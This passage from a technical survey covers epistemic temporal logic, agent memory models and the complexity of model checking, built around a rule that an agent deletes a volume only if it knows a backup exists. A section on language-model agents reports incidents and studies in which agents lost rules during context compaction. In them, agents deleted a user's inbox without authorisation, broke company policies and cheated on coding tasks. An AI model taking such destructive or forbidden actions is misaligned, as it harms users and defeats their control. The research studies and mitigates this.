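> ∃π ∃π′ p_π U ((p_π ∧ ¬p_π′) ∧ X G(p_π ↔ p_π′))

It requires two traces and a time such that p holds in the first trace up to and including that time, fails in the second at that time, and has the same truth value in both at every later time. KLTL can move from one run to another with K_a, but the rest of the formula then describes the new run and cannot refer back to the old one. KLTL therefore cannot compare two traces step by step over an unbounded future. The proof again uses pairs of systems that differ in a single place and that short KLTL formulas cannot distinguish.

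These results seem to contradict the 2014 paper that introduced HyperLTL. Clarkson and colleagues state there that HyperCTL*, an extension of HyperLTL that allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula, subsumes epistemic temporal logic. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that HyperCTL* does not contain KLTL under the ordinary semantics, because a quantifier inside a formula reaches only runs that share the current run's past, while an agent may be unable to rule out a run that differed from the beginning. They agree that HyperCTL* can express KLTL under a more general semantics from the earlier paper, in which a quantifier over paths can also choose truth values for extra atomic facts.

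Bozzelli and colleagues therefore add past operators and a quantifier over all runs at the current time. In their logic, K_a φ means that φ holds now in every run where agent a's observations have matched those in the current run so far. The translation from KLTL needs only two trace variables, and the new logic is strictly more expressive than both KLTL and HyperCTL*. It can also express distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their observations. For example, if the agent has seen the backup's job number and the operator has a list of the jobs that succeeded, they have distributed knowledge that the backup exists, even though neither knows it alone.

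Finkbeiner and Siber place KLTL below a first-order logic called FO[<,E], whose variables range over pairs of a trace and a time. The symbol < orders times within one trace, and E(x, y) means that x and y have the same time, possibly on different traces. To translate K_a φ at x, we require φ to hold at every y such that E(x, y) holds and agent a has made the same observations on both traces up to that time. FO[<,E] can therefore express everything in KLTL. It can also express everything in HyperLTL, including the formula above that KLTL cannot express, so FO[<,E] is strictly more expressive than KLTL.

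HyperQPTL is stronger still. It adds quantifiers over atomic facts to HyperLTL, and Markus Rabe showed in 2016 that it can encode KLTL. The new quantifiers can mark a time for all traces at once, which is what the example of the quiet moment needs:

> ∃q ∀π ¬q ∧ X(¬q U (q ∧ ¬p_π ∧ X G ¬q))

Here q is true at exactly one time after the start. Because the formula fixes q before it quantifies over traces, that time is the same for every trace, and p must be false at that time in all of them.

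### Choosing a formalism

KLTL can state every requirement in the table below, but HyperLTL is often enough. Much depends on whether the fact in question can change. Take the duty to find out, b → F K_a b. It fails in a run with a backup if, at every time, some run without a backup has looked the same so far. In principle this could be a different run each time. But if b is settled at the start and the system is an ordinary one with finitely many states, a single run without a backup can look the same forever. We can then state the duty as

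> ∀π ∀π′ (b_π ∧ G(obs_π = obs_π′)) → b_π′

In the example this is false for the lost and failed runs, as it should be.

The shortcut can give the wrong answer if the model excludes some infinite runs by assumption. Suppose that a successful job sends nothing, while a failed job always triggers an alarm eventually, with no limit on the delay. After a success the agent never knows that the backup exists, because an alarm may still come. But no failed run stays silent forever, so the HyperLTL formula is true. A deadline avoids the problem, since the agent's observations then need to be compared only up to a fixed time. It also makes the duty more useful by limiting the wait. Bollig gives a system in which an observer always learns of an error eventually, but with no upper bound on how long this takes.

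The same reasoning gives formulas for two other duties. The duty to delete once the agent knows of a backup, F K_a b → F delete, becomes

> ∀π ∃π′ F delete_π ∨ (¬b_π′ ∧ G(obs_π = obs_π′))

so in every run, either the agent deletes or some run without a backup looks the same forever. The duty never to learn whether the volume contains medical records (m) becomes

> ∀π ∃π′ G(obs_π = obs_π′) ∧ (m_π ↔ ¬m_π′)

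so every run has a companion that looks the same and in which the volume's contents are of the other kind. If the fact can change over time, the example of the quiet moment shows that HyperLTL is not enough in general for any of these three duties.

In the table, "fixed fact" means that the fact is settled at the start, the system has finitely many states, and no assumption excludes any of its infinite runs.

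| Requirement | KLTL formula | Simplest sufficient formalism | Survives removing runs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe action, if the local state determines the action | G(delete → K_a b) | LTL: G(delete → b) | yes |
| Safe action, otherwise | G(delete → K_a b) | HyperLTL with ∀∀ | yes |
| Duty to act once known | F K_a b → F delete | HyperLTL with ∀∃ for a fixed fact, otherwise KLTL | no |
| Duty to find out | b → F K_a b | HyperLTL with ∀∀ for a fixed fact, otherwise KLTL | yes |
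| Duty not to learn | G(¬K_a m ∧ ¬K_a ¬m) | HyperLTL with ∀∃ for a fixed fact, otherwise KLTL | no |
| Nested knowledge before acting | G(delete → K_a K_o b) | HyperLTL with ∀∀∀ | yes |

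## Choosing what the agent is assumed to remember

In the running example, the agent's screen is blank at time 2, so the agent knows that a backup exists only because it remembers the message from time 1. An agent whose software keeps only the current screen would no longer have that information. Anyone modeling an agent therefore has to decide which past observations to include in its local state.

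### Five ways to build the local state

Let o₀, o₁, …, o_m be the agent's observations from the start of the run until now. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, define three local states from them:

- Under synchronous perfect recall, the default so far, the local state is the whole sequence o₀ … o_m.
- Under clock semantics, it is the pair (m, o_m), the time and the current observation.
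- Under observational semantics, it is o_m alone.

With bounded memory, the agent has a finite set of memory states and a rule that computes the new memory state from the old one and the latest observation. Its local state is the memory state together with the current observation.

Asynchronous perfect recall is for agents that remember everything but cannot count the steps in which they observe nothing new. In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi model this by removing consecutive repetitions from the agent's sequence of observations, so that blank, blank, "done" becomes blank, "done". *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (2010) defines perfect recall without assuming that the agent can tell the time.

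The table shows whether K_a b holds at time 2 of the delivered run. The last two columns instead show whether the agent in the failed run knows that there is no backup, in a different system where the network never loses a message. The stored bit starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when "done" appears.

| Memory model | Local state at time 2, delivered run | K_a b? | Reliable network: K_a ¬b at time 1? | At time 2? |
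| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous perfect recall | blank, "done", blank | yes | yes | yes |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | blank, "done", blank | yes | no | no |
| Clock | 2, blank | no | yes | no |
| Observational | blank | no | no | no |
| One stored bit | 1, blank | yes | no | no |

Under clock semantics, the agent knows b at time 1 but no longer knows it at time 2, because its local state is then the same in all three runs. A single bit of memory restores this knowledge. To learn from silence, the agent must also be able to tell the time. On the reliable network, a blank screen at time 1 means that the job failed, but an agent that cannot tell time 1 from time 0 cannot rule out that it is too early for the message. With both the bit and a clock, the agent knows at time 2 that there is no backup.

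If one local state determines another, an agent with the first knows every plain fact that an agent with the second knows. The local state under synchronous perfect recall determines all the others in the table. Clock semantics and asynchronous perfect recall are not comparable, since each gives the agent some knowledge that the other doesn't.

### What goes wrong when the model and the agent differ

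Suppose the agent's software keeps only the time and the current screen, and the agent deletes the volume at time 2 of the delivered run. An auditor who assumes perfect recall sees "done" in the log, concludes that the agent knew about the backup, and approves the deletion. But the agent had the same information as in the failed run, so if it is deterministic, it would have deleted the volume in that run too and destroyed the only copy.

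The opposite mistake is to use clock semantics for an agent that does store the bit. The epistemic rule then forbids deletion at time 2 in every run, even after "done". If the company allows deletions only at time 2, the agent can never delete anything.

When a designer is unsure how much an agent remembers, it is safer to assume less for a rule such as G(delete → K_a b), because a wrong assumption then causes only some missed deletions. For a rule that requires ignorance, it is safer to assume more. For example, a rule may forbid an agent to learn whether a volume contains medical records. One screen shows the volume's number, and a later screen lists the numbers of all medical volumes. Neither screen reveals the secret by itself, so the system would pass a check under observational semantics, but an agent that remembers the first screen learns the answer from the second.

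### How the laws of knowledge change

An agent with perfect recall that once knew φ continues to know that φ held:

> P K_a φ → K_a P φ

The proof uses a fact that Halpern and colleagues show to be equivalent to perfect recall. If the agent has the same local state at (r, n) and (r′, n′), then every local state it had earlier in r also occurred in r′ by time n′. Suppose K_a φ held at an earlier time k of r, and let (r′, n′) be any point where the agent has the same local state as at (r, n). The agent's local state at (r, k) also occurred in r′ at some time k′ ≤ n′, so φ held at (r′, k′) and P φ holds at (r′, n′). This is true of every such point, so K_a P φ holds at (r, n).

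With perfect recall, the law holds whether or not the agent can tell the time. It fails under clock semantics in the delivered run, where the agent knows b at time 1 but at time 2 no longer knows that a backup ever existed. Even with perfect recall, the agent may not know that φ is *still* true, since φ can become false, as when a backup expires. But if the agent knows that φ will always hold, it will always know φ: K_a G φ → G K_a φ.

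Halpern and colleagues look for complete sets of axioms, from which every valid formula follows. Their language has "next" and "until" but no past operators. Without perfect recall, the S5 properties and the usual laws of time are enough, even if the agents have clocks. For synchronous perfect recall, they need to add only

> K_a X φ → X K_a φ

so that an agent that knows φ will hold at the next step will know φ when that step comes. An agent that cannot count steps may violate this. Suppose that a download link always appears at time 1, stays on the screen, and works only at time 1. At time 0, the agent knows that the link will work at the next step. At time 1, it sees the link but cannot tell how long it has been there, so it does not know whether the link works. Asynchronous perfect recall therefore needs a different and longer axiom. An early draft of the 1995 textbook conjectured that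 K_a G φ → G K_a φ would be enough, but van der Meyden disproved this in 1994.

Perfect recall also makes reasoning harder. For a single agent, deciding whether a formula is valid takes polynomial space without perfect recall and doubly exponential time with it. For two or more agents and a language with common knowledge, deciding validity takes exponential time without perfect recall, but with it no algorithm can decide validity and no complete list of axioms exists.

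### Strategies for several agents

Memory matters in a similar way when designers ask what agents can achieve. A strategy assigns an action to each of an agent's local states. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express questions such as whether two agents, each acting only on its own local state, have strategies that together guarantee a goal whatever the rest of the system does. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved in 2011 that no algorithm can answer all such questions for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, which can respond differently to each of infinitely many histories.

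With a fixed amount of memory, the problem becomes decidable because each agent has only finitely many strategies. An agent with one stored bit, two possible screens and three possible actions has 16 possible rules for updating the bit and 81 for choosing an action, which makes 1,296 strategies. Two such agents have about 1.7 million pairs of strategies, and a computer can check each pair against a finite model. If no pair works, agents with more memory might still succeed.

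### Finding the least memory that is enough

Fagin and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that an agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so a finite-state machine is the standard example of a machine that forgets. But in a short interaction, such an agent needs only enough memory to store the whole history.

To follow a rule, an agent usually needs to remember much less than its whole history. To find out how much, we start from synchronous perfect recall and treat two histories as equivalent if the knowledge test gives the same answer after both, and continues to do so whatever the agent observes next. One memory state for each class of equivalent histories is enough. If the agent knows b after every history in a class, then b holds at every point with that memory state, so the agent still knows b when it remembers only the class. If it knows b after none of them, then b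 is false at some point with that memory state, so the agent still does not know b.

The example has two classes, histories with "done" and histories without it, so one bit is enough. Suppose instead that each backup lasts exactly 30 steps from the moment "done" appears, and that the message comes at most once. The agent must then remember how many steps have passed since the message. This gives 30 classes in which it knows that the backup exists and one in which it doesn't, so it needs five bits.

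The number of classes is finite if the system has finitely many states and the rule concerns one agent's knowledge of a present fact. In the worst case, the agent can keep its information set and update it at each step.

How much an agent gains from remembering more depends on the task. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, used clock semantics to study agents that must agree on a value even though some of them may crash. In one protocol, each agent stores only the time and the set of values it has seen. If it also stores how many messages it received in the latest round, it can sometimes decide earlier. For example, an agent that hears only from itself knows that all the others have crashed. Also storing the count from the round before allows still earlier decisions if agents may decide at different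 times, but not if they must decide simultaneously.

### Forgetting with and without noticing

An agent has forgotten φ if it once knew φ and no longer knows that φ ever held. It can never know that it has forgotten a particular fact φ. Only true things can be known, so if the agent knew that it had once known φ, it could infer that φ had held, and would therefore not have forgotten it.

But an agent can know that it has forgotten *whether* something was true. Suppose that the backup service always sends either "done" or "failed", the network is reliable, and the agent has a clock but no other memory. In every run, the agent knows the result at time 1 and its screen is blank at time 2. At time 2 it therefore knows that it has forgotten the result and can look it up in a log. With the original unreliable network, a blank screen at time 2 could also mean that no message arrived, so the agent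 cannot tell whether it has forgotten anything.

An agent that follows the epistemic rule can safely forget about the backup, because it can still ask the operator before deleting. Forgetting the rule itself is much worse, because the agent then has no reason to ask. This cannot happen in the formal model, where the rule is built into the agent's program. But the instructions of an AI agent based on a language model are often sentences in the text it reads, so they are part of its local state and it can lose them.

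### What language-model agents forget

A language model chooses its next action after reading its context, a text with a maximum length measured in tokens (words or parts of words). When the context is nearly full, the software around the model usually has a model write a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. It is a form of bounded memory in which a language model decides what to keep. Recurrent networks also have bounded memory, because they carry a state of fixed size from step to step. Other agents store text outside the context and retrieve parts of it when needed. Anything they fail to retrieve is missing from their local state when they act.

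In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her inbox anyway and she had to run to her computer to stop it. In an account quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue said the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

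Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. They gave an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar task and instruction, compacted its context after 100,000 tokens, and then told it to continue, but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

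Other experiments confirm that the missing rule is the cause. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as "never send email outside the company" and later asked them to break the rule. With the rule in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. In a subset of 81 compaction episodes, the models broke 40% of the rules missing from the summary and none of those that had survived in it. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with a summary that lacked the rule, and the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the summary, it stopped breaking the rule.

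This looks like a kind of forgetting the agent cannot detect, because a summary without the rule could equally well come from a conversation in which nobody gave one. The loss also depends more on which model writes the summary than on which model reads it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Compaction had much less effect on rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing private data, than on arbitrary company policies. The deletion rule probably falls in between.

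Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted 20 real sets of agent instructions using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the summarising prompt of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds only 10% did.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. The first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth was missing 1.93, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions,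 summaries lost 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of those about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Ordinary performance scores may not reveal this loss. In the same study, among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the longest contexts scored almost the same when compaction came earlier and more often. Forgetting also does not explain every violation, because the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction.

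### Keeping the rule in the local state

The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and copy them unchanged into the new context. When Chen did this, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero in all seven models. The models still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test, so they had not just become more cautious.

This requires someone or something to recognise the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read only the user's messages and add any constraints it found to a list, which they attached to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of conversation, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. On a two-choice test, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

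Repeating a rule after compaction may not be enough if the summary has changed the task. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. At least one summary had turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam, which may explain some of these failures.

Zerhoudi and colleagues add a check that can detect forgetting. Their method classifies each line of an agent's instructions, keeps safety rules in full and shortens the rest. A program then checks that every identified rule remains, and marks the result as unsafe if one is missing and cannot be restored. The method kept 96% of the rules over five rounds. Retrieval likewise always includes the rules that apply to the current topic, instead of selecting them by similarity to the query. In their test, this retrieved all the relevant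 items, compared with 73% for the best language-model retriever.

Facts that a rule depends on need similar care. If a summary contains the words "backup confirmed", but the summariser might have produced them from "backup requested" in a run without a backup, the agent does not know b. An ordinary program can avoid this problem by setting a bit when "done" arrives, provided that the summariser cannot change the bit.

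*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) follows this approach for a robot arm controlled by a language model. The software stores an obstacle's position outside the model's context, and its tools plan and check a route before the arm moves. Avoiding the obstacle therefore does not depend on the model remembering an instruction from hundreds of steps earlier.

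## Checking a model against the rule and what it costs

A model checker is a program that decides whether every run of a model satisfies a requirement. For KLTL, the model is a transition system with a finite set S of states, some of them initial, and transitions from each state to its possible successors. It also specifies which atomic facts hold in each state and what each agent observes there. The runs are the infinite paths from the initial states, and the model-checking problem is to decide whether a formula φ holds at time 0 of every run.

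The system is finite, but an agent with synchronous perfect recall can have infinitely many local states, one for each sequence of observations. The checker therefore cannot list the local states and test K_a b in each.

The running example has eight states up to time 2. At time 0 the job has either succeeded (s₀) or failed (f₀). The system moves from s₀ to d₁ if the message arrives and to l₁ if the network loses it, and it moves from f₀ to f₁. At time 2 it moves from d₁, l₁ and f₁ to d₂, l₂ and f₂ respectively. Nothing is deleted after that, so we can ignore later times.

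If the agent's local state determines whether it deletes, the checker can use the plain rule G(delete → b), which it checks by visiting the eight states. The rest of this section covers requirements that need the knowledge operator.

### Comparing pairs of histories

As the HyperLTL version of the rule showed, an agent breaks G(delete → K_a b) exactly when it deletes in one history and another history with the same observations up to that moment has no backup. To look for such a pair, the checker runs two copies of the system side by side:

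1. It starts with all pairs of initial states that give the agent the same observation.
2. From each pair it moves both copies forward one step, and keeps the new pair only if the agent again observes the same in both.
3. It reports a violation if the agent deletes in the first state of a pair and b is false in the second. If it runs out of new pairs without finding a violation, the rule holds.

The checker does not store histories. If a pair remains at time m, the agent's observations have matched at every step up to m, as perfect recall requires.

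| Time | Pairs the checker reaches |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (s₀, s₀), (s₀, f₀), (f₀, s₀), (f₀, f₀) |
| 1 | (d₁, d₁), (l₁, l₁), (l₁, f₁), (f₁, l₁), (f₁, f₁) |
| 2 | (d₂, d₂), (l₂, l₂), (l₂, f₂), (f₂, l₂), (f₂, f₂) |

The checker reaches 14 of the 64 possible pairs. If the agent always deletes at time 2, (l₂, f₂) and (f₂, f₂) are violations, and the path to (l₂, f₂) gives the lost and failed runs as a counterexample. If the agent deletes only after "done", it deletes only in d₂. The screen is blank in d₂, l₂ and f₂, but d₂ is paired only with itself because its run had shown a different screen at time 1, so the rule holds.

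A system with n states has n² pairs, so a million states give up to a trillion pairs, though the number grows only polynomially. If the model excludes some infinite runs by assumption, the checker must first remove every state from which no permitted run continues. Otherwise it may report a violation that relies on an impossible history.

The checker can use the same pairs to test the duty to find out, b → F K_a b, if the truth of b is fixed at the start and the model excludes no infinite runs. It looks for a cycle of pairs in which the first copy has a backup and the second does not. In the example, the lost and failed runs give such a cycle.

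Nested knowledge needs more copies. For G(delete → K_a K_o b), the checker runs three, one for each trace in the HyperLTL version of that rule, and there are at most 8³ = 512 triples. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio (2010) proved that a checker can decide requirements about the present and past in time |S|^(2|φ|), where |φ| is the length of the formula, provided no knowledge operator is negated. For a fixed formula this is polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the operators are nested. The bound is loose, since it gives |S|⁸ for delete → K_a b, which needs only |S|² pairs.

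### Following the whole information set

Some rules require ignorance, such as G ¬K_a m, which forbids the agent from ever knowing that a volume contains medical records. The agent breaks this rule if m holds in *every* history that fits its observations. The checker has to follow all of those histories, because a single pair cannot show this.

It does so by attaching the agent's information set I to each state s. When the system moves from s to s′, the new information set is

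> I′ = { t′ : t → t′ for some t in I, and the agent observes the same in t′ as in s′ }

The checker uses the subset construction: it takes every state the agent considered possible, moves each one step forward in every possible way, and discards the results that do not fit the new observation. In the example, the agent starts with {s₀, f₀}. After "done" its information set is {d₁}, and after a blank screen it is {l₁, f₁}. At time 2 these become {d₂} and {l₂, f₂}.

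The checker evaluates K_a b by testing whether b holds in every member of I, then treats K_a b as an atomic fact of the extended state. This leaves a pure LTL formula. An ordinary LTL checker translates the formula's negation into an automaton and looks for a run that the automaton accepts.

Eight states have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and only five of them occur in the example. In the worst case, though, a large share of the subsets occur, and a system with 1,000 states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many for any computer to list. The checker does not have to keep them all in memory. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2019) describes a procedure that explores one path at a time. It stores the current state, one bit per state for each agent's information set, and a counter. With one agent, if any path violates the formula, then some violating path starts repeating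 itself within |S| · 2^(|S|+|φ|) steps. Counting that high takes only about |S| + |φ| bits, so the procedure needs little memory, although it may take exponential time.

Nested knowledge can require a second construction. To evaluate K_a ¬K_o m, the checker first attaches the operator's information set to each state and evaluates K_o m. The agent may be unsure of both the system's state and what the operator considers possible, so the agent's information set is a set of these extended states, each of which already contains a set. If both levels of knowledge belong to the same agent, one construction is enough, because K_a ψ has the same truth value at all points the agent cannot tell apart.

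The cost comes from repeating this step. Eight states have 256 subsets. A collection of 256 objects has 2²⁵⁶ subsets, or about 10⁷⁷, and one more step gives a number with more than 10⁷⁶ digits. (The true maximum is higher still, because each extended state also contains a system state.)

### Counting the constructions a requirement needs

Cohen and Lomuscio showed how to avoid many of these steps. Their method starts from the negation of the requirement, which describes a counterexample, and rewrites each K_a p as "agent a does not consider it possible that p is false". The checker can show that an agent considers something possible by guessing one other history, but to show that the agent does not, it has to rule out all of them, which takes a subset construction. The table counts these constructions for five requirements that must hold at every point.

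| Requirement | Meaning | Subset constructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| delete → K_a b | The agent deletes only if it knows of a backup | 0 |
| delete → K_a K_o b | The agent deletes only if it knows that the operator knows of a backup | 0 |
| ¬K_a m | The agent never knows that the volume has medical records | 1 |
| delete → K_a ¬K_o m | The agent deletes only if it knows that the operator does not know about the records | 1 |
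| ¬K_a ¬K_o m | The agent never knows that the operator does not know about the records | 2 |

Older algorithms performed one construction for each level of nesting. Cohen and Lomuscio compare the two approaches on a six-state system in which a sender passes one bit to a receiver through a channel that may delay it by a step. Once the receiver has held the bit for one step, it knows that the sender knows that it has the bit, and each further step adds another such level. The claim for two steps has four nested operators. To check it, the older algorithms build a model at least as large as an exponential tower of four 2s with a 6 on top. The new bound is 6¹⁸ computation steps, or about 10¹⁴.

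Safety rules of the form "act only if you know" take the least computation to check, even when they refer to several agents. Requirements that somebody remain ignorant take more, and requirements that mix knowledge and ignorance take the most.

### Complexity by memory model

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them in the worst case. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, which here is the model and the formula together. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and k-EXPSPACE allows a tower of k exponentials. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem with polynomial memory. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem or proved that none exists.

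The table draws mainly on *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024), the extended version of the 2019 paper. The alternation depth of a formula counts changes of agent among nested knowledge operators. It is 1 for K_a b and K_a ¬K_a b, and 2 for K_a K_o b.

| Memory model | Formulas | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | LTL without knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
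| Observational | LTL with knowledge and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Clock | LTL with knowledge and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | LTL with knowledge, alternation depth 1 (for example, one agent), no past operators | PSPACE-complete |
| Synchronous perfect recall | The same with past operators | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | LTL with knowledge, alternation depth at most k, no past operators | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
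| Perfect recall | LTL with knowledge, any alternation depth | Decidable, non-elementary |
| Perfect recall | LTL with knowledge and common knowledge among two or more agents | Undecidable |

"Non-elementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the checking time for all formulas. Where the table mentions perfect recall without "synchronous", the result holds whether or not the agents can count steps.

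Under observational semantics, the checker compares the reachable states that give an agent the same observation, so it needs no information sets. Under clock semantics, it needs only one set for each time m, containing the states the system can reach in exactly m steps. In the example, this set is {d₂, l₂, f₂} at time 2. Every agent starts from the same set and rules out the states that do not fit its own current observation, so nested knowledge and common knowledge require no further sets.

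With perfect recall, each agent has its own set. The exponent in the table is k − 1 rather than k because the checker builds an enlarged model for every level except the last, which it explores one path at a time. Common knowledge makes the problem undecidable because the checker must follow chains of histories of any length, in which the agent cannot tell the first history from the second, the operator cannot tell the second from the third, and so on. Such chains can encode the successive steps of an arbitrary computation.

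One exception is a system whose agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once, such as bridge players who bid and play cards in front of the whole table, or processors on a shared bus. *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* (Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, 2007) proves that the problem stays in PSPACE for these systems, even with common knowledge. All agents receive the same messages, so the checker can store one shared record of what the broadcasts rule out. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano found the same complexity for synchronous agents with perfect recall that never learn to distinguish two histories they once could not tell apart. That condition excludes the deletion agent, which learns from the message "done".

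A designer can sometimes avoid checking for common knowledge. As shown earlier, two agents that must delete their copies at the same moment, and only if there is a backup, need common knowledge of the backup. But if each agent's local state determines what it does, the checker can verify the plain LTL formula G((delete_a ↔ delete_c) ∧ (delete_a → b)) instead.

Bounded memory reduces to the observational case, because the checker can include each agent's memory in the states of the model. With one stored bit, the example has at most 16 states. The model grows exponentially with the number of agents, since it must contain every combination of their memories. If an agent remembers its last n observations, the model also grows exponentially with n. For a single software agent with a small, known memory, a bounded-memory model is usually the best one to check, because it takes little computation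 and does not assume the agent still has information it has discarded.

Two problems can both be PSPACE-complete yet differ in how their running time grows with the model, which matters in practice because formulas tend to be short and models large. For a fixed LTL formula without knowledge, the running time grows linearly with the model. Engelhardt and colleagues found a fixed formula about one agent with perfect recall for which the problem is already PSPACE-hard as the model grows. For clock semantics, they found fixed formulas for which the problem is hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and lies inside PSPACE.

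The cost also depends on the temporal logic. In the branching-time logic CTL, a phrase such as "on every path" or "on some path" must precede each temporal operator. CTL can express the deletion rule, and a checker can decide any CTL formula with knowledge in polynomial time under observational semantics. The exact complexity under clock semantics is open. Huang and van der Meyden (2010) announced in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* that the problem was PSPACE-complete, and the 2019 paper repeated this. The 2024 version corrects the claim, because the proof establishes hardness only for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, as van der Meyden confirmed.

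### How the bounds developed

The first systematic results came in the 1980s, when Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi studied how hard it is to decide whether a formula is true in some system, or in all systems, of a given kind. They classified logics of knowledge and time by seven criteria, such as whether agents have perfect recall and whether the language includes common knowledge, which gave 96 logics. Their results show how hard it is to reason about a specification before anyone has built a system, but not how hard it is to check a particular system.

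In *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall*, van der Meyden and Shilov (1999) proved that model checking is decidable but non-elementary for several agents with perfect recall, and undecidable once the language includes common knowledge. Their algorithm used exponential memory even for a formula with a single knowledge operator. Engelhardt and colleagues reduced this to polynomial memory for one agent. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano then found the exact complexity for every alternation depth, solving a problem that had been open for twenty years.

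### How one knowledge operator can need exponential memory

The results so far leave out past operators, which requirements about earlier events often need. For example, an engineer may want a monitor to eventually know that a fault has occurred, and someone with a secret may want an observer never to know that a secret event has occurred. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* that with past operators the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even for formulas that never alternate between agents. It is already EXPSPACE-hard for formulas with one agent and one knowledge operator.

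Formulas with past operators take more resources to check because two histories can end in the same system state but differ in what happened earlier. For example, a volume may have been shared with an outsider in one history and never shared in the other. The checker therefore cannot determine from a set of system states alone whether the agent knows that the volume was once shared. It has to store pairs of a system state and a state of an automaton that keeps track of the formula. The number of automaton states can be exponential in the length of the formula, so a single information set may need exponentially many bits.

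To show that exponential memory is sometimes unavoidable, Bollig and colleagues encode a tiling puzzle. The task is to fill a grid 2^m cells wide with coloured tiles so that the colours of touching edges match. A run lists the tiles row by row, each with its column number in m bits. Horizontal neighbours are next to each other in the run, so a short formula can compare them. Vertical neighbours are 2^m cells apart, and the proof uses knowledge to compare them. Each run also places two tags on cells of the grid, and the agent sees everything except the tags. At the end of the grid the agent therefore considers every placement of the tags possible. The formula

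> K_a(the tags mark vertical neighbours → their colours match)

then checks all the vertical edges at once. It recognises vertical neighbours by using past operators to compare their column numbers bit by bit.

The formula G(delete → K_a b) also has one knowledge operator, yet checking it takes little computation. The two cases differ in two ways. First, the formula in the proof grows with m, while the pair search is efficient for a fixed formula about the present. Second, the knowledge operator in the requirement is negated. The checker has to decide whether no run solves the puzzle, so a counterexample is a run in which the agent knows that the colours match. To confirm that the agent knows this, the checker must follow every history the agent cannot rule out.

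Both differences are necessary for the lower bound. If the formula is fixed, the automaton that tracks it has a fixed number of states, and polynomial memory is enough. If the formula grows but has the form G(delete → K_a ψ), where ψ contains no knowledge operators, the checker can run two copies of the system and look for ¬ψ in the second. This is LTL model checking with past operators, which is in PSPACE. The new lower bound therefore doesn't apply to a safety rule of this form, even if its condition about the past is long.

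The EXPSPACE result also covers deadlines, such as "within 1,000 steps", with the number written in binary. In the definition used there, a deadline applies to the first time the required fact holds. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that the problem is 2-EXPSPACE-complete under the more common definition, which accepts any time within the limit.

### Tools

The two best-known model checkers for knowledge are MCMAS and MCK. MCMAS combines observational semantics with CTL. MCK, developed by Peter Gammie and Ron van der Meyden, supports observational and clock semantics and both kinds of perfect recall, with linear or branching time. Engelhardt and colleagues noted in 2007 that MCK severely restricts how users can combine temporal and knowledge operators under perfect recall, because the general problem is so hard. A third tool, DEMO, uses formulas that describe how events such as announcements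 change what agents know, which in effect gives the agents perfect recall.

MCMAS can check the deletion rule if the modeller puts the agent's memory into its state. MCK can check the rule directly under perfect recall. An engineer with only an ordinary LTL checker can build the two-copy system by hand and check that the pair never reaches a violation.

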